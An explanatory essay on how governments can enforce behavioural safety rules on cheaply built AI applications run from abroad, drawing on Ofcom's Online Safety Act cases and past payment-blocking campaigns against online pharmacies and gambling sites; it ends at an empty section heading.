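# Enforcing safety rules on cheaply built AI applications run from abroad

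## Why is an AI application run from abroad hard to regulate?

An AI application, such as a girlfriend chatbot, homework tutor or photo editor, is often a small program that passes each request to another company's model and returns the answer under its own name. Developers call such a product a thin wrapper because its maker adds little more than instructions, an interface and billing. Wrappers are cheap to make, so small firms and individuals can sell them from almost anywhere to anyone with a browser and a bank card.

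Governments have begun to set behavioural safeguards, which are rules for how an AI application treats its users. These rules may require it to refuse a request, show a warning, check a user's age or respond to a crisis. For example, a chatbot should not carry on sexual role-play with a child, and it should direct a suicidal user to help. A company with offices and bank accounts in the country that makes the rule has good reason to obey it, because the government can seize its assets or summon its staff. An offshore operator, meaning a seller outside the country whose users it serves, may have no assets or staff there.

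Authorities faced the same difficulty before AI, when offshore gambling sites and illegal online pharmacies sold to customers in countries that forbade the trade. Authorities in those countries could seldom reach the sellers, so they turned to intermediaries: the banks, domain registrars, search engines and, later, app stores that sellers needed to reach or charge customers. Whether the same approach can work on AI applications depends a good deal on how developers build them.

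### The parts of a thin wrapper

Suppose two developers want to sell a companion app, which lets users carry on a continuing conversation with an invented AI character. They first need a model, which provides nearly all of the app's functions. They can buy access from a model supplier, a company that runs a model and charges by the amount of text it processes and produces. To do this, they open an account, accept the supplier's usage rules and receive a key that identifies them in every request their program sends. Or they can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. They then rent processors from a cloud company or pay a service that already runs the model for many customers. Either way, the company that trained the model has no account it could close to cut them off.

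The developers next write the instructions, a page or so of text that the program sends to the model before every conversation. The text gives Mia an age, a history and a manner of speaking. It may also include safety rules, such as avoiding sexual talk with anyone who mentions school or giving a helpline number to anyone who mentions suicide. The program stores past chats and sends parts of them back to the model, so that Mia seems to remember them. No outside business takes part in this step, so the developers can add or delete a rule in a minute without anyone else noticing.

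The rest is ordinary web commerce. A hosting company rents them the server that holds the program and its users' accounts. A registrar sells them a web address for a few dollars a year and records it with a registry, which keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. To charge for subscriptions, they sign up with a payment processor, which connects them to the Visa and Mastercard networks through an acquiring bank. This bank gives a merchant its card-payment account and takes responsibility for its transactions. If they want Mia on phones, they submit the app to Apple and Google, which review it before listing it. If the app is refused, the same product can run in the phone's browser. They find customers through search engines, advertising networks and social media.

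Both the model supplier and the developers can add safeguards. The supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests. The developers can write a refusal into the instructions, run a second program that scans messages for signs of danger, or require an age check before sign-up. The developers control all of these except the training, and if the model is open-weight, they can also retrain it to stop refusing. So it makes sense for lawmakers to put the duty on the developers, who operate Mia and decide how it behaves, but they are also the party a foreign state is least able to reach.

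### The laws that set the safeguards

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the statute that most directly addresses products like Mia. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, wherever the operator is based. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the app must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual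 conduct. An injured user can sue for an injunction and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, but if the company has no American assets, enforcing the judgment may be harder than winning it.

Since 25 July 2025, section 12 of the UK's Online Safety Act has required services on which users can share pornography to use a "highly effective" age check to keep children away from it. The *Confirmation Decision* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator, against the provider of fapello.com sets out how Ofcom applies that phrase. Facial age estimation, matching a face to a photo identity document and credit-card checks can all qualify, but a box that visitors tick to declare their age cannot. Services that publish their own pornography have a parallel duty, as Alexandros Antoniou of the University of Essex explains in Inforrm's *Age checks*. The maximum fine is £18 million or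 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

These duties fit a companion app badly. Section 12 excludes pornography that consists only of text, with or without emojis, so Mia's written role-play falls outside the age-check rule however explicit it becomes. The section also covers only services where one user can come across what another user has made or shared. An app in which each customer talks privately to Mia does not obviously qualify, although this is arguable because the Act has a provision on when a bot counts as a user. An app that generates pornographic images for its customers looks much more like a publisher with a duty of its own. SB 243 is similar, since its sexual-content rule for minors covers images and direct urging but does not plainly cover written fiction. A regulator that wants to stop sexual role-play with children therefore has to check first that its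 own law forbids the form the app provides.

China went furthest, with a rule on human-like AI that took effect on 15 July 2026, described in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule forbids content that manipulates users' feelings to lead them into poor decisions, and content that feeds extreme emotions or unhealthy habits in minors. Apps must warn users against relying on them too heavily, and no service may aim to replace social interaction. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which are among China's largest technology firms and entirely within the state's reach, responded to these demanding safeguards by withdrawing their companion apps.

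### How far fines reach

Ofcom's recent cases are the best available evidence of what a regulator can do to foreign operators with fines alone. The evidence is indirect, because nearly all of Ofcom's targets run pornography sites and only one of those discussed below runs an AI application. But like the makers of cheaply built AI applications, these operators are small, based abroad and required to put a safeguard between a product and its users.

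In the one AI case, Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for having no age check and £5,000 for failing to comply with a demand for information. Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, a nudify tool, which turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. The company geoblocked the UK shortly after the investigation opened, refusing visitors who appeared to be there, and later paid the fines. Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, reported in early 2026 that this £55,000 was all Ofcom had collected from more than £3 million in fines on six companies.

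That ratio makes the fines look less effective than they were. Suzanne Cater, then Ofcom's head of enforcement, told the same reporters that two of the six penalties were interim ones in wider investigations and two others were not yet due. The only clearly overdue debt belonged to AVS Group, a company that City AM's *Ofcom flexes Online Safety Act with ignored fine* traced to a virtual mailbox in Belize. Ofcom (2025) had fined AVS £1 million in December over its 18 adult sites, and another £50,000 for failing to respond to information requests. Many companies use the same address without an office there, and the BBC asked whether AVS even knew about the case, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Fines Adult Website Provider £1 Million* (2025). Yet by the time Cater spoke, AVS had installed age checks that Ofcom accepted, even though it had not paid.

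In February 2026 Ofcom fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million for missing age checks and £50,000 for not answering an information notice. Ofcom's *Investigation into 8579 LLC’s compliance* (2025) records that one of the company's sites, justpornflix.com, still had no adequate age check on the day of the decision. Ofcom had dropped two other sites from the case because they seemed to have passed to another company, Reply Buzzer Ltd, before it reached even a provisional view. It had to start again on those two sites by opening a separate investigation into Reply Buzzer, and by May 2026 it was also examining whether that company had failed to comply with an information notice.

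The provider of fapello.com was even harder to identify, and Ofcom never learned who it was. The site had about 650,000 to 850,000 British visitors a month in late 2025, and its only known contact was a Gmail address. Ofcom wrote to that address four times between April and early November 2025 and got no reply to its questions about age checks. On 19 November it sent notice of a formal investigation and got an answer the same day. Over the following week the correspondent asked which age-check service to use, then for time until the second quarter of 2026. Ofcom replied that the deadline had passed in July. The site had age checks running on 27 November, eight days after the investigation opened.

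Then Ofcom demanded the site's worldwide revenue and a list of every service its provider ran. On 13 January 2026, one day before the extended deadline for answering, the provider removed the age checks and geoblocked the UK. The email announcing this said that there was "no legal entity, registered company or corporate structure" behind the site, only a private individual outside the country, who owed Ofcom no information. In July, Ofcom (2026) imposed penalties of £630,000 on the provider, whose name it still did not know. The order of events suggests that the provider objected less to the age checks than to the questions about money, though the emails do not prove it.

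Other cases fall between these. Kick Online Entertainment, which has no connection with the streaming service Kick, added an acceptable age check to its site after Ofcom provisionally decided against it. Youngtek Solutions added acceptable checks to all four sites under investigation. Ofcom (2026) fined it £500,000, plus £100,000 for answering an information request late. The provider of Xgroovy, like that of fapello.com, first added age checks and then blocked British visitors, before Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 in September 2026. Of these seven operators, three kept serving Britain behind age checks, three shut British visitors out, and 8579 LLC was still in breach on at least one site when Ofcom fined it. Only Itai Tech is publicly known to have paid its fine.

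It is hard to tell how much offshore operators pay in fines. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) response, from August 2026, reports £6.1 million in fines under the Act between April 2025 and June 2026, against nine companies that were abroad or had no stated location. Ofcom declined on legal grounds to say how much it had received. Its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts 2025-2026* show £1.112 million received in online safety penalties in the year to March 2026. But they show £1.875 million under the same heading for the year before, when Ofcom had not yet issued a fine under the Act, so the totals evidently include other penalties.

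Ofcom explains in *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) that, to collect from a company with no British assets, it must find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. It also says that some providers deliberately register where they have to disclose little information. Ofcom can ask a court to order intermediaries to cut off a site that stays in breach, but not solely because a fine is unpaid. An operator that adds age checks or leaves the British market can therefore keep ignoring its fine without risking a block.

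Most of these operators seem to have responded to the opening of a case rather than to the fine. Itai Tech, Kick, fapello.com and Xgroovy all changed course before any final penalty, and the breach that Ofcom found at Youngtek had ended eight months before the fine. AVS is the exception, since its checks were still inadequate when it was fined £1 million. Even operators with nothing to lose in Britain except their British traffic often gave way once a regulator singled them out. That is a better record than the unpaid fines suggest, but enforcement is slow. Ofcom took more than fourteen months from its first email about fapello.com to the penalty, and by early 2026 it had investigated 30 of the more than 100,000 companies it regulates. That pace will do little to deter two people who can launch a companion app in a few weeks. Ofcom continues to issue fines, including a further £875,000 against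 four porn companies on 30 November 2026 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*).

### Operators who can comply and operators whose harm is the product

The cases suggest that whether an operator wants mainstream customers matters more than where it is registered. Operators that do want them depend on card payments, app stores, advertisers and a name that customers trust, and a safeguard reduces their sales without destroying the business. A pornography site can still sell to adults after turning children away, and a companion app can still charge for conversation after adding a crisis message. A regulator, or an intermediary acting in its place, can push such an operator towards compliance because the business can be both lawful and profitable.

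Other operators sell a product that is itself harmful, and Undress.cc is the clearest example. Ofcom fined its operator, Itai Tech, for failing to check visitors' ages, but even a perfect age check would have let an adult upload a photograph of a colleague and receive a fake nude. To protect the colleague, the tool would have to refuse to make the picture, and a nudify tool that refuses has almost nothing left to sell. Pressure can lead such an operator to close, withdraw from one country or move to new suppliers, but it is unlikely to lead the operator to make its product safe.

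Outward signs are a poor guide to whether an operator will add a safeguard. AVS had a mailbox in Belize and did not answer official requests, so it looked intent on evading the law permanently, but it eventually put working age checks in place. The operator of fapello.com had no company and still installed checks within eight days. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are mainstream companies, yet they withdrew. It is more useful to ask whether the product would still make money with the safeguard in place. The answer can differ from one safeguard to the next. A companion app that makes its money from sexual role-play, for example, might readily accept a suicide protocol but persistently resist an age check.

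### Why it is easier to close an illegal seller

Campaigns against unlicensed casinos and rogue pharmacies had a simpler aim than any rule about behaviour, because the seller had no right to serve the customer at all. Every sale was a breach, so an investigator could prove the case by confirming that the seller had no licence and making one test purchase. Success was also easy to recognise, because the site stopped selling.

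A companion app is usually lawful to sell, and any breach lies in how it responds to a particular user at a particular moment. The app may behave well in a hundred conversations and badly in the next, when a fourteen-year-old mentions a school report late in a long chat. An investigator has to know which situations to test, and test each one enough times to tell a missing safeguard from an occasional lapse.

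A regulator may have to test a service to find out whether its safety measures work, even when the measure is a simple age check. AVS had age checks on its sites when Ofcom fined it. Ofcom's Oliver Griffiths said, in remarks carried by Central FM, that the checks did not test for a live face, so a visitor could get through by holding up a photograph of somebody else. Payment records and the home page would not have revealed this flaw, so somebody had to try to cheat the check. Ofcom judges age checks on whether they are technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and its guidance warns that even an approved method may fail if a site implements it badly. A companion app is harder to test because it has to respond to whatever its users type, while an age check has only one question to answer about each visitor.

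Evidence about an app's safeguards can also go out of date. A safeguard can disappear when the developers delete a sentence from the app's instructions or switch to a cheaper model, even though the app looks the same. When an illegal pharmacy that was closed reopens, the change is at least visible. Ofcom's staff examined fapello.com on eight dates between November 2025 and January 2026 to establish what was in place and when, and they were checking only one website's compliance with one duty.

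Closing an AI application is also a worse outcome than closing a counterfeit pharmacy, which few people would miss. When the Chinese companion apps shut down, one user, Li Linlin, lost a character with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she cried for days. Even if such attachments are unwise, the closure took something from adults whom the law had no need to punish. When the aim is to make an application behave properly, shutting it down is at best a partial success.

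### Four tests for a lever

If the operator is often out of reach, the next step is to examine what would happen if each intermediary in the supply chain refused to deal with Mia's makers until they added safeguards. Four questions help determine how promising each intermediary is as a point of enforcement.

A state can more easily enforce rules through an intermediary service when few firms supply it. It can negotiate with two app stores or a few card networks, and it can legislate for them knowing that they have lawyers and assets within reach, but it can do little about a service that thousands of firms sell from every continent. Having few suppliers does not by itself make a service a chokepoint, because many operators must depend on the service and be unable to replace it quickly.

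The other half of that definition concerns speed and cost. A new web address takes minutes and a few dollars, while a new card-payment account may take weeks and involve a bank asking who owns the business. A lever's usefulness depends on how long the operator takes to recover compared with how long the enforcer takes to act. If regulators need six months to remove something that the developers can replace in an afternoon, the lever mostly produces work for regulators. Fines are awkward by this measure because the company that owes the fine may be the easiest part of the chain to replace. For example, two sites apparently passed from 8579 LLC to Reply Buzzer.

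An intermediary must also be able to see the misconduct. A bank sees a merchant's name, the amounts and the complaints, but not the conversations. A registrar sees a name and a contact address that may be false. A hosting company can tell that a server is busy. An app store's reviewers can try the product, but they see only how it behaves that day. The model supplier is unusual because the conversations pass through its machines, though it may not be allowed to read them and may not be able to recognise a child from a few lines of text. An intermediary that cannot observe a breach has to rely on someone else's report or treat whole categories of business as suspect and drop well-behaved companion apps along with the bad ones.

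The last test is how the operator responds to pressure. It can comply, leave one country, or carry on through another supplier. Displacement, in which an operator or its customers move to a new route after an old one closes, can leave users worse off than before. Stanciuc reports that some Chinese users tried to upload their old chats to other services and rebuild their companions there. Those services did not necessarily have better safeguards than the ones that closed. An operator is more likely to comply if the intermediary can state what must change, check that it has changed and restore the service afterwards, but the operator must also want the service back. Mia's makers might well rewrite her instructions to keep a place in the app stores, while the owner of a nudify tool has little reason to accept the same offer.

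## Did cutting off payments work against illegal pharmacies and gambling sites?

An offshore seller can replace most of its suppliers in an afternoon, but the bank that lets it accept cards is much harder to replace. Two American campaigns tried to exploit this. In 2006 Congress told banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites. From 2011 the owners of drug and software brands bought counterfeit goods online, found out which bank had taken the money and complained to Visa. Both campaigns made it harder for sellers to take cards, but many sellers in each case found another way to get paid.

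### How a card payment works

Every Visa or Mastercard purchase involves at least five parties. Suppose a customer (the cardholder) orders $100 of pills from an online pharmacy (the merchant). The pharmacy sends her card number and the price to its bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the customer her card. The issuing bank checks that she has the money. It also sees some facts about the seller, including a merchant category code, which is a number for the seller's line of business. If the issuing bank approves the purchase, it sets the $100 aside and sends it to the acquiring bank a day or so later.

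The acquiring bank bears most of the risk. A cardholder can dispute a payment many months later, and if the pharmacy has vanished by then, the bank must cover the refund. The card network can also fine the bank when one of its merchants breaks the rules. Banks therefore vet merchants before opening an account, and many refuse online pharmacies and pornography sites.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how banks that accept high-risk sellers charge them heavily. An ordinary shop might pay its bank less than 2 per cent of each sale, while a high-risk seller might pay 10 per cent or more, plus a fee of up to $2 per transaction. The bank also commonly holds back 10 per cent of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and the seller can lose all the money held back if somebody alleges a crime. Finding and setting up a replacement account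 can take weeks.

### What a seller loses with its account

The accounts of RX-Promotion, a Russian pharmacy business, provide rough figures on this. They became public when RX-Promotion and a rival hacked each other during a feud. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues checked the accounts against orders they had placed themselves. RX-Promotion was an affiliate programme. It ran the online shops, arranged the card payments and had suppliers post the drugs, while independent advertisers found customers through spam and manipulated search results. The advertisers typically kept 30 to 40 per cent of each sale.

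Between March and September 2010 RX-Promotion took $7.8 million, or about $1.11 million a month. A bank that held back 10 per cent for 180 days would at any time have had six months' worth in hand:

10% × $1.11 million × 6 = about $670,000

With a 90-day holdback, the bank would hold about $330,000. If it closed the account and kept the money, RX-Promotion would lose both that sum and its card sales. RX-Promotion kept about 29 cents of each dollar of sales after commissions, drugs, postage and card processing, so four weeks without sales would cost it roughly another $300,000. The total loss would be between $630,000 and $970,000, compared with a profit of $1.3 million for the whole seven months.

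A seized web address costs far less to replace, though the seller also loses any customers who would have used the old one. RX-Promotion spent $114,000 on all its domain names in those seven months, so one closed account could have cost it five to nine times that much.

This calculation assumes that all sales went through one account, that the bank kept everything it held and that a replacement took four weeks. A seller with accounts at several banks would lose less. A small seller would also lose less, because the holdback grows with turnover. A shop that takes $5,000 a month could lose at most $3,000, and a new one could lose hardly anything. The threat of losing an account is therefore strongest against an established business.

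In May 2010 a complaint from Visa led an Icelandic bank to close the accounts that RX-Promotion used for sales of controlled drugs such as oxycodone. These drugs brought in 48 per cent of its revenue when customers could pay for them by card. Its payment provider took twelve weeks, until 2 August, to open new accounts with banks in Azerbaijan. Meanwhile RX-Promotion paid large fines and made a loss in at least one month. In September, with card payments working again, it had its best month of the period and kept more than 30 per cent of its revenue as profit.

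### What happened after a complaint

Kirill Levchenko and colleagues had first suggested banks as a weak point in 2011. They found that only three acquiring banks served the sites advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam emails they studied. The banks' share of sales may have been different, because the programmes that sent the most spam did not necessarily sell the most. Still, the finding suggested that an enforcer might need to persuade only a few banks.

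*Priceless*, by several of the same researchers, tested the idea. For about two years, they followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software, and attempted 676 purchases, of which the sellers put through 429. The researchers' card issuers then told them which acquiring bank and merchant account had received each payment. The money went to 30 banks, though most pharmacy orders went through just 12, in countries such as Azerbaijan, Latvia, Georgia, Mauritius and China.

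Meanwhile, brand owners had begun making their own complaints. A drug or software company would buy a counterfeit of its product and report the purchase to the card network, which identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained the dates and targets of about 170 such complaints, most from November 2011 onwards. In all but a handful of cases, the targeted account disappeared from their data within 30 days.

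To find out how a closure affected the seller, the researchers looked at the next order they placed with the same programme after each account dropped out of use. Of these accounts, 48 had drawn a complaint and 185 had not. An account without a complaint might have closed because too many customers wanted refunds, the bank had become nervous, or the seller had changed payment provider.

| Result of the next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
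|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank, another account | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks. Sellers replaced 36 per cent of the accounts that drew no complaint with another at the same bank, but only 10 per cent of those that drew one. The programme PharmCash, for example, had one account at a bank in Mauritius and one at a bank in Georgia when brand owners complained about both in November 2011. It lost both accounts and opened another at each bank. After a second round of complaints, it lost those too and moved to two banks in China.

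The last row is less encouraging for enforcers. Among pharmacies, the researchers' orders were no more likely to stop going through after a complaint (13 per cent) than without one (18 per cent). Brand owners may have complained mostly about the larger programmes, which had the money and contacts to find another bank. The share rose only among software sellers, from 18 per cent without a complaint to 38 per cent after one, and the 38 per cent represents only six accounts out of 16. If three of those six sellers had found a new bank, the difference would have disappeared.

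A failed order does not prove that a shop had closed, because some sellers had learned to recognise test buyers and turn them away while still serving real customers. The researchers also paid only with Visa, so they would have missed sellers that had switched to another payment method. On these numbers alone, a complaint usually led to a seller losing its bank but seldom put it out of business.

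### Why the campaign against counterfeit software went further

The researchers also read Russian-language forums where the programmes' advertisers talked to one another, and posts there make the collapse in counterfeit software more convincing than six accounts alone could. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. Another forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for its pirated copies), and wrote a week later that all the programmes had closed.

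One software company had caused most of this. It complained about every programme the researchers had found, and about each new account a programme opened. Stefan Savage, a co-author of *Priceless*, told KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a computer-crime news site, that the company acted so quickly that it nearly shut down the whole trade, including sales of other firms' software. A bank takes on a risky merchant because it expects to earn high fees for some time, so the merchant is no longer worth having if a complaint and a fine are sure to follow within weeks.

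The company was also lucky in its timing. Four banks had handled nearly all the payments to software sellers, and one of them, Latvijas Krajbanka in Latvia, was failing in an unrelated banking crisis at almost the same time. It is impossible to tell from the data how much of the sellers' trouble came from the company's actions and how much from the bank's failure, but the failure would not explain why sellers also lost the new accounts they opened at other banks.

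Drug makers pursued the pharmacies less thoroughly, and the pharmacy trade was larger, richer and better organised. Complaints still hurt it in ways the table does not show. A manager of one pharmacy programme wrote in June 2012 that Visa had been imposing fines of $25,000 for every domain that offered brands such as Viagra. He said that all the sizeable programmes had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars and that some banks had dropped pharmacies completely. Later that year Savage reported that banks had roughly doubled their charges on new pharmacy accounts. A successful programme kept only 10 to 20 per cent of its revenue as profit, and card processing already took about 10 per cent, so a doubling would consume at least half the profit.

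Complaints were also cheap, since a test purchase cost only a few tens of dollars. The complainant needed no court order or co-operation from the seller's government, but had to be willing to start again each time the seller reappeared. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" only raises sellers' costs, and that persuading sellers to give up takes sustained attention to each programme.

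### How the sellers adapted

Since every complaint began with a test purchase, many pharmacies tried to block test buyers. Fourteen programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders. Others refused cards from particular issuing banks, which forced the researchers to find more banks willing to help. RxCashCow, which also traded as RxPayouts, began asking new customers for a scan of their driving licence. Real customers disliked this too, and one advertiser complained that only about a tenth of his orders were now being completed. A few programmes stopped taking new customers and sold only to existing ones, who could account for about 30 per cent of sales.

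Only a brand's owner could complain about a counterfeit, because nobody else could be certain that the seller lacked permission. Two software programmes exploited this by removing the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands, and they kept their accounts. Several pharmacies tried something similar by replacing Viagra with sildenafil, its generic name. They were still selling prescription drugs illegally, but they hoped to leave the brand owner without grounds to complain.

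Sellers also lied about what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments carried the correct merchant code. In June 2011 Visa put the pharmacy codes on its high-risk list and required banks that took on such merchants to have at least $100 million in capital. In the study's last eight months, about half of the pharmacy payments were miscoded as cosmetics, groceries or something else, and in the last two months nearly 70 per cent were. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Such arrangements broke the card network's rules whatever the goods were, and many banks closed the accounts as soon as they found out.

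Some programmes stopped accepting cards, at least from some customers. After losing several accounts, the pharmacy programme 4RX stopped offering Visa to Americans but still offered it to visitors who appeared to be in Europe, so the complaints had protected customers in only one country. Other programmes tried Western Union, PayPal, electronic cheques, cash on delivery and Bitcoin, but few buyers used them. Savage wrote in the comments on the KrebsOnSecurity article that for most goods American customers would not use an unfamiliar payment method, and that sales fell by a factor of about ten.

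He made an exception for people who want something badly, such as someone seeking oxycodone or a committed gambler, because they will put up with an awkward way of paying. In his view, gambling sites lost their casual American customers when they lost Visa and Mastercard, but a determined player could still find a way to pay. If he is right, cutting off cards protects people who are only mildly interested more than people who already have a strong habit.

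### The American law on gambling payments

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, signed in October 2006, made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payment for an unlawful online bet, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules requiring payment companies to identify and block such payments. The Act did not make it a crime to place a bet, and it left the question of which bets were unlawful to existing federal and state laws.

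For cards, the rules rely largely on merchant codes. When the acquiring bank opens an account for a gambling site, it assigns the site a gambling code. Every payment request includes the code, so the card network or the issuing bank can recognise a bet and refuse it automatically. The network should also test whether merchants are using the right codes and watch for suspicious payment volumes. This scheme was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Non-exclusive examples of policies and procedures*, in July 2026. A company can instead comply by vetting its business customers, but regulators expected card companies to prefer codes, according to Doyle and Yeh's 2009 report for Congress, *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and Its Implementing Regulations*.

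A payment code identifies the type of business but not whether a particular bet is legal. Gambling and the Law (2008), the website of the law professor I. Nelson Rose, gives the example of a Californian who bets online with a bookmaker licensed in California. Everyone agrees that he may bet on a horse race from home. The same bet is illegal if he places it from Utah, but his bank sees the same code and does not know where he is. Some payment companies had already decided to refuse all gambling, legal or not, because the profits did not justify the risk. Regulators concluded that they had no power to make these companies accept legal bets.

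Banks had asked for a government list of illegal sites as a simpler alternative, but the regulators refused to draw one up. They would have had to interpret every state's gambling laws, possibly in conflict with the authorities that enforced those laws. They also expected that payments would often go to a company with a different name from the site's, and that operators would change their payment details as soon as they were listed.

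Regulators exempted most payments made by other means, such as cheques, bank transfers and automated payments between banks. The text of the Act published by GovInfo, the federal documents service, allowed them to exempt any payment that was not "reasonably practical" to identify and block. A cheque passing between banks, for example, carries a code for the payer's account but none for the payee's business. Only the bank that dealt directly with the gambling site had to make checks, and an offshore site could choose a bank abroad. American banks did not have to stop customers from wiring money to overseas casinos, because the regulators could think of no practical way to do it.

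### Who left the American market and who replaced them

The Act had its first effect years before any bank had to apply these rules. Congress passed it on Saturday 30 September 2006. *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand* (Mark, 2006) reported that by Monday three of the world's largest online gambling companies, all British and listed on the stock exchange, had reacted. PartyGaming, which ran Party Poker, announced that it would stop taking real-money bets from Americans as soon as the president signed the Act. The final payment rules did not appear until November 2008, and regulators later moved the compliance deadline from December 2009 to June 2010. In 2006 the listed companies were responding to the threat of prosecution.

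Privately owned rivals stayed and took over many of the customers. Card Player's *Poker Site Stances on Act Show in Weekend Tourneys* compared the big tournaments just over a week after the vote with those of the previous week. Party Poker's main Sunday event drew almost 500 fewer entrants, and the company had to add nearly $82,000 of its own money to reach the guaranteed prize. Attendance rose at Full Tilt and Ultimate Bet, which still accepted Americans. Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* reports that Full Tilt and PokerStars went on to make hundreds of millions of dollars in the market their competitors had left. It was published after PartyGaming agreed to pay $105 million to settle with prosecutors over its business before the Act.

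A law meant to protect Americans had therefore removed the companies that were easiest to hold to account, because listed companies publish their finances and their directors can lose a great deal if prosecutors charge them. Rose argued in 2008 that the departure of these companies made room for unscrupulous operators and made it harder for players to find a site they could trust. He had an interest in the matter, since some of his clients were private companies that still took American bets, but the tournament figures support his account of where the players went.

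Rose also thought the Act was getting credit for what the Justice Department had done by other means. By his account, the department had frightened card companies into blocking gambling payments and large search engines into dropping gambling advertisements. It then went after Neteller, a payment service that players could use instead of cards to move money to and from gambling sites. Neteller had reportedly moved more than $10 billion between American customers and offshore sites from 1999 to 2007. To avoid prosecution, it agreed in 2007 to leave the American market, pay $136 million in penalties and return $96 million to customers. Prosecutors charged its founders under older laws, not the new Act.

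Neteller's departure closed one large route, but players and poker sites found others, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York later described in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011). The blocking worked in the sense that American banks and card issuers were by then "largely unwilling" to process payments for poker. But according to the indictment, PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker hired payment processors who invented hundreds of online shops that claimed to sell things such as jewellery and golf balls, so that players' deposits looked to banks like ordinary purchases.

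Banks discovered and closed many of these accounts. Prosecutors alleged that PokerStars and Full Tilt therefore looked in late 2009 for banks that would knowingly process the payments. One was SunFirst, a small bank in Utah. Its vice-chairman allegedly agreed to take poker payments after a processor and an associate offered to invest $10 million for more than 30 per cent of the bank, and he received a $20,000 "bonus". An associate of the processor wrote in an email that they hoped to buy three or four banks in all. Few offshore businesses could afford such an investment, but it shows how much a payment route was worth to companies that handled billions of dollars in deposits.

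The pharmacies and the poker companies had found the same weakness in merchant codes. The code depends on what the merchant tells its bank, so a dishonest merchant can get past an automatic block by describing itself as a grocer or a jeweller. A test purchase is harder to evade, because the payment leads to the merchant's real account whatever code it uses. The automatic blocking Congress chose could cover millions of payments at once but missed sellers that lied. The brand owners' test purchases caught those sellers, but only one account at a time.

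### The indictments of April 2011

On 15 April 2011, a day players still call Black Friday, prosecutors charged eleven people, including the founders of the three poker companies, with illegal gambling, bank fraud and money laundering. A court froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries. The government seized five of the companies' web addresses and asked for at least $3 billion in penalties and forfeited assets.

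Online poker traffic fell within days of the indictments. Associated Press (2011) reported figures from PokerScout, which counts players at online tables. Before the indictments, an average of more than 77,000 people worldwide were playing for real money at any moment. From the Saturday to the Tuesday afterwards, the average was just over 60,000, a fall of 22 per cent. Traffic fell by 24 per cent at PokerStars, 45 per cent on the network that included Absolute Poker and 49 per cent at Full Tilt.

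Americans made up about a quarter of the world's online poker players at the time, so a fall of this size suggests that few of them moved to another site that week. Some moved over the following months to Bodog and the poker rooms on the Merge network, which had not been charged and still accepted Americans. Even so, the indictments interrupted offshore poker more sharply than the previous four and a half years of payment blocking had. Batt (2021), writing for a gambling-industry news service, said that offshore gambling had continued "largely without interruption" until the day of the indictments. The gaming lawyer Behnam Dayanim told him that the Act had not substantially reduced illegal online gambling.

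Both the Act and the prosecutors contributed to the result. Four of the nine charges rested on the Act, and the bank-fraud charge existed only because the companies had to deceive banks that were refusing their payments. Payment blocking did not stop the poker companies, but it pushed them into conduct that was much easier to prosecute. No one can say how much of the fall came from the frozen accounts, because the arrests and the loss of the web addresses happened on the same day.

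The poker companies were also unusually good targets. They were large, and their founders could be identified and found. Some of those charged were American citizens, and agents arrested two of them in the United States that morning. The companies could also gain from settling. Agreements that the Department of Justice announced shortly afterwards let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their seized web addresses again and keep offering poker for money outside the United States. In return, they had to refuse deposits from American players and accept an independent monitor. PokerStars survived, and its owners sold it in 2014 for $4.9 billion. Its founder, Isai Scheinberg, was not sentenced until 2020, when he received a $30,000 fine and no prison term.

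Enforcement also tied up players' money. In June 2009, well before the indictments, the government ordered four banks to freeze about $34 million that payment companies were due to pay some 27,000 poker players. The money belonged to the players, who had broken no federal law by betting. An enforcer that closes a payment account has to decide what happens to customers' balances. This matters more for a service that holds deposits than for a pharmacy that is paid order by order.

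### Payment blocking in other countries

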